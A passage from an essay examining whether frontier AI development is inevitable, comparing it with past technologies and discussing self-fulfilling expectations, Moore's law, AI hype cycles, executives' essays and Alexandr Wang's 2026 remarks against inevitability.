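| Fission results, 1939–40 | A few physics groups | Low for experiments | Low | About five years to a bomb | Easy in the United States through journals; impossible in Germany |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Low | Low until publication | About four years to insulin | Moderate, through grants |
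| Human cloning and inherited editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Low for a state | Low until a birth | Decades | Hard |
| Biological weapons | Dozens of states | Low next to nuclear weapons | Low | A few years, with doubtful military value | Very hard |
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states, of which nine have them | Billions of dollars | High, because of reactors and enrichment plants | A few years | Moderate, by tracking uranium and plutonium |
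| Mirror life | None yet | Large | Low | At least a decade, for little benefit | Moderate for now, through funders |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Perhaps a dozen companies, mostly American and Chinese | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more for a leading model | High for data centers, low for research | Months | Moderate for chips and electricity; hard for what the chips compute |

AI is most like nuclear weapons in its cost and in how few groups can build it. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data center's electricity use much as they track uranium, whereas a germ weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. The difference that most hinders restraint is how quickly AI can pay off. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* notes that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, which makes strict regulation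 harder to achieve than it was for nuclear power.

Checking would also become harder over time. If better methods kept cutting the computing needed for a given result as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost between $6 million and $25 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. Hundreds of organizations could then afford it, and their data centers would be much harder to spot. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs would therefore weaken every year, unless it also slowed research into better methods or lowered its limits as those methods improved.

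## How talk of inevitability affects what gets built

In 1939 Joliot's team rejected Szilard's plan for secrecy partly because they doubted that everyone else would keep to it, and their refusal made that doubt come true. People who say that nobody can stop AI may also help make their claim true, whether or not they intend to. A company has less reason to stop if it expects its rivals to continue, and a government has less reason to intervene if it expects them all to continue regardless.

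Merton, who counted multiple discoveries, also named this kind of belief in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A self-fulfilling expectation is a belief about the future that causes people to act in ways that make it come true. In Merton's example, a rumor that a sound bank is about to fail causes depositors to rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Belief has less power over machines than over banks because confidence can't make a bad design work, but it can determine whether anyone funds the attempt to find out if a design works.

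### From promise to requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about future technology affect what people do now. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced a collection of research on the subject in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. The field's main idea, as Nerlich (2017) explains it, is that people who describe a future prompt others to act on it, for instance by investing, and these actions "pull those futures into the present."

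The process goes roughly like this:

1. Someone promises that a technology will solve an important problem. According to Joly and Le Renard (2021), the promise needs legitimacy, which comes from a problem people care about, and credibility.
2. Funders, journalists and officials repeat the promise until most people in the field take it for granted.
3. The promise becomes a requirement, a step that van Lente (2000) examined in *Forceful Futures*. A company without a program of its own now has to explain why, and researchers who accepted money have to show progress.
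4. More money and staff follow, and rivals match them.
5. The technology improves. People take this as proof that the forecast was right and overlook how much they did to make it so.

Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before there is a product to sell, because investors cannot yet judge what the technology is worth. Van Lente and Rip described an example in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998). Engineers had been working separately on thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back. People then began to speak of "membrane technology" as a single promising field, and research programs and organizations formed around that name.

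Suppose that investors will pay for a technology only if they think it has at least a 20% chance of working within ten years. How much their belief matters depends on what would happen without their money:

| Role of the belief | Chance of success with the money | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| It fulfills itself | 40% | 2% |
| It only describes | 40% | 38% |
| It is hype | 3% | 2% |

If a technology has a 40% chance of success with private investment and a 2% chance without it, either optimism or pessimism can prove right, because whether investors fund it depends on what everyone expects. But if it would have a 38% chance without them, perhaps because universities could do the work on cheap computers, the investors' optimism mostly reflects prospects the technology already had. Once they have paid, an outsider can't easily tell these two situations apart.

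### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. He predicted it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chip makers kept roughly to that pace for decades. Fisher and Severini note that Vinge and Kurzweil both used the trend as a template for technological progress in general, and that Altman has written of "Moore's Law for everything".

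MacKenzie argues in *Knowing Machines* that Moore's law came true partly because people in the industry believed it and planned accordingly. He compares a technological trajectory to an institution, which lasts because people have a stake in it and expect it to last. A company designing a chip to sell in three years has to guess how good its rivals' chips will be. If it expects them to keep to Moore's law, it and its rivals, who reason the same way, will aim for roughly the predicted level, because a worse chip wouldn't sell and a much more ambitious one might be late or unreliable.

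From the early 1990s the American chip industry put these expectations in writing. Its roadmaps, which European and Asian companies later helped prepare, set targets for about fifteen years ahead and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to meet. Suppliers of lenses, chemicals and test equipment could then work toward the same dates. Companies seem to have assumed that their rivals would at least keep up with the roadmap. The 1994 edition gave 2001 as the date for chips with 180-nanometer features. The 1997 edition moved the date up to 1999, and Intel was selling such chips that year. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

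In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress would have slowed if companies had kept their research teams the same size, but they hired enough people to stay on schedule. The expectation was probably not their only reason, since the profits from selling better computers could also justify the hiring.

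The industry did not achieve everything it expected to. Around 2000 Intel expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but faster processors produced too much heat, and in 2004 it canceled a 4-gigahertz model. With the same planning habits, Intel kept doubling the number of components on its chips but missed its speed target. A shared forecast can organize people's work, but only toward something physically practical.

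AI companies have no common roadmap, but they can see how quickly their rivals' models improve and plan to match them.

### AI promises that failed

AI researchers made large promises long before they could keep them. The linguist Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* how funders in the United States and Britain cut support after official reports in 1966 and 1973 found great enthusiasm but disappointing results. Researchers call these periods of reduced funding AI winters.

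In the 1980s the US government tried again with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that the program's justifications sound familiar. Supporters promised new military capabilities and business opportunities, and warned that a foreign rival, then Japan, might take the lead. The program spent $1 billion and, in AI Now's view, failed to meet even its own goals. This is a little harsh, since the program helped pay for the parallel computers built by the company Thinking Machines, but it did not produce the intelligent machines its planners wanted.

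Such failures are common. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers who study technological promises, writes that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". The AI cases also suggest that talk explains only part of the present boom. The promises of the 1980s were much like those of the 2020s, but computers were far weaker then, and the promises were mostly unfulfilled.

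In 2025 AI Now drew a different lesson, arguing that talk of AGI concealed "the shallowness of today's AI models". That judgment has held up poorly. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, and independent computer checks confirmed the proof. But AI Now also argued that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into chips and data centers, and that can be true even if the models aren't shallow.

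### Money and the pressure to be first

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in January 2026 that this would be "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta then raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for the year at every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. An executive who has promised superintelligence would find it awkward to announce a spending cut, though the higher figures could also reflect more expensive equipment or growing demand.

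Governments make such commitments too. In a 2022 study of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argued that this leads to lock-in, because past spending has to earn a return and past promises have to be kept. Their argument is an interpretation of what governments wrote, and they did not measure spending.

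Fisher and Severini apply the idea to AGI. They argue that people who think AGI is coming are under immense pressure to get there first, and that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Recognizing how uncertain the forecasts are would leave governments and companies more room to decide. Their study is a history of ideas, so it doesn't test whether any particular company invested for this reason.

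Their argument also requires people to believe that the first to build AGI would gain something that latecomers could not. Without that belief, someone who is sure that AGI will arrive whatever she does could reasonably save her money and wait to buy it from whoever builds it. The belief that drives a race is therefore that a large prize is within reach and that others are trying to win it. A company could believe this and still think that governments might well stop everyone, in which case it might race even harder to finish before they did.

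### Two chief executives' essays

The most detailed study of how AI executives write about the future, Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), compares two essays from the fall of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds four habits in both essays. Altman and Amodei both present themselves as sober observers before making sweeping predictions. They describe AI as the next stage of a long history, and they mention dangers without changing their forecasts. Neither discusses competitors, revenue or investors, so each company seems to be acting for humanity rather than for itself.

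Altman makes AGI look inevitable by telling a long history that runs from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to a coming Intelligence Age. He sums up the technical story in three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this leaves out the companies that bet on deep learning, the investors who paid for it and the rival methods they passed over.

Some of the evidence is weaker than Barkett acknowledges. Altman wrote that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", so he acknowledged that people have to want it. When Amodei wrote of where humanity "was already headed", he meant democracy and the rule of law, not AGI, and he hedged the claim. He did call powerful AI probably inevitable in January 2026, but in a different essay.

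Barkett argues that two competitors with such different public images had good reason to tell different stories, so the story they share probably comes from their companies' position. Two essays cannot establish this, and Barkett grants that imitation or common market pressures may account for part of the resemblance. The study also doesn't examine readers, so it shows how the essays could make AGI seem inevitable, but not that they persuaded anyone.

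Barkett agrees that chief executives write essays about AI to please investors and reassure regulators, but thinks this explanation is incomplete, because publishing the essays also makes an executive someone the public expects to make decisions about AI. If the essays were only a sales pitch, disclosure rules might be enough to correct them. Barkett would also set up public forums where companies have to argue as businesses with interests, and where participants identify points where development could take another direction.

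### Inevitability as an excuse

Promises attract people who want a technology, whereas calling it inevitable mainly influences people who don't, because they may conclude that opposing it is a waste of effort.

Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organizations, described in *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management* (2008) how managers choose one system out of several and then present it, along with the changes it brings to people's jobs, as something technology has made unavoidable. Employees are less likely to argue with a decision if they don't recognize it as one. They could check the manager's claim by finding out whether similar companies had bought a different system.

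Engineers sometimes use the same argument to excuse themselves. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder and a different group of colleagues interviewed members of a prominent open-source project for making deepfakes, which put one person's face on another's body in a video. People have used such programs to make fake pornography of real women. The developers tended to see the technology as neutral and its spread as inevitable. They also appealed to the free software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. The researchers found that these beliefs were central to what the developers thought they were responsible for and could do about misuse.

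The developers may well have been right that deepfakes would spread without them, since other programs could do the same thing. But they decided how easy their own program was to use and whether to help a stranger who wanted it for pornography. The interviews also can't show that the developers held this belief before they began the work. Someone who enjoyed the work might have adopted the belief later to justify it, much as Hinton gave his "normal excuse" decades after the prospect of discovery had drawn him to the field.

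AI Now similarly accuses governments of using inevitability as an excuse to do nothing about the harm that existing AI causes. It argues that talk of AGI gives the debate "a veneer of inevitability", because if one company doesn't build AGI, another supposedly will. Yet by AI Now's own account, the Biden and Trump administrations used investment and executive power to push American companies ahead, so the excuse seems to have discouraged regulation but not support for the industry.

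AI Now also blames people who warn that AI could end humanity, arguing that they make it sound powerful and therefore worth having. OpenAI's history supports this, since its founders were partly reacting to what Google might do with AGI. But the same kind of warning also motivated the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in 2026.

### Alexandr Wang's objection

On November 22, 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued against inevitability on X while responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, and he thought AI models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. But he criticized "lazy thinking" in the industry, the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is how to build it safely. He also opposed any "handover" of society to AI. The next day, he wrote that "this path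 is not inevitable" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

Wang's claims that superintelligence is arriving and that the path is not inevitable are consistent if he means that the machines are close but people can still decide how far to let them improve themselves and how much to hand over to them. But then his view is close to that of the colleagues he calls lazy. If he meant that people could decide against superintelligence altogether, he did not say how. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, who agreed with much of the post but pointed out that Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed that training of new frontier models stop immediately and that an international agreement be negotiated with China.

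Wang did give examples of choices Meta had made. It had delayed its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than build AI that improves itself. Both policies may be sensible, but the second would be easy for Meta because it already has billions of users to serve. Wang also wrote that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". Altman and Amodei appear important in Barkett's reading because they are guiding humanity toward its destination, while Wang appears important because he could help humanity choose a different destination.

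Lichtenberg reports that the post had more than 8 million views in its first half day and alarmed both Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former speechwriter, and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence. Announcing that superintelligence is near can therefore create opponents as well as investors, as Jedlička's theory would predict.

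### Whether talk causes or only describes

A claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. A company that sells flood insurance does better when people expect floods, but the floods may still come. The belief that nobody could stop the development of thinking machines is also older than today's investment in them. Wiener and Vinge both held versions of it, and neither was raising money for an AI laboratory.

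Talk of inevitability may also reflect competitive pressures that would exist without it. Executives would still see rivals releasing better models and customers switching to them. If the talk mostly reflects these pressures, persuading executives to talk differently would achieve little, and inspections and penalties would do more. Talk should matter most where each side would hold back if it trusted the other, as in some accounts of the race with China.

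People who deny inevitability have interests too. Campaigners need supporters who think they can win, and officials gain power if the public believes that regulation works. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity unless governments halt it. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rejects the idea that AI is inevitable and defends people's right not to build it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three depend on determinism, because even Gebru's institute expects AI to deepen inequality unless people reorganize research.

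This stretches the word too far. Someone who warns that disaster will come unless people act is giving them a reason to act, which is the opposite of fatalism. But one can fairly object that a group also narrows people's choices when it presents its own plan as the only escape. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such stories reach policymakers.

To learn whether talk of inevitability changes what people build, researchers would have to know what the same people would have done if they had heard something else. The dates of public statements help only a little. It is hard to tell whether Altman's essay attracted investment, even though, like Amodei's, it announced no product or technical result that could have done so. OpenAI had released the preview of o1 eleven days before the essay, and it announced $6.6 billion in new funding nine days after it. Investors had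 been negotiating for weeks and had plenty of other reasons to invest.

Private documents can be better evidence, because the writers aren't addressing the public. Altman's 2015 email to Musk shows that he was arguing from inevitability before he had an AI company to promote, but he was writing to a potential donor. Records of what executives told their own staff, or of what boards discussed before approving a data center, would be more revealing.

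To measure the effect on opinion, researchers could give some doctoral students or legislative aides an article that presents AGI as certain to arrive, and give others an article with the same technical facts that presents it as depending on decisions. They could compare how many in each group supported regulation or wanted to work at a frontier laboratory. This would improve on the London survey, which could not show whether belief in inevitability came before support for fast development. The experiment still would not show whether those opinions affect how many data centers companies build.

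Companies whose leaders change what they say may provide the most useful evidence. Amodei came to demand a slower pace during 2026, and Anthropic then postponed a training run. This fits the idea that talk matters, but his growing fear of AI could explain both the new language and the delay. Wang's statement rejecting inevitability may be a better test because he announced no new restrictions with it. Meta planned to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. If its spending and training runs keep growing in 2027 as they would have anyway, the statement will have had little effect on what Meta builds, though it may still have influenced legislators and voters.
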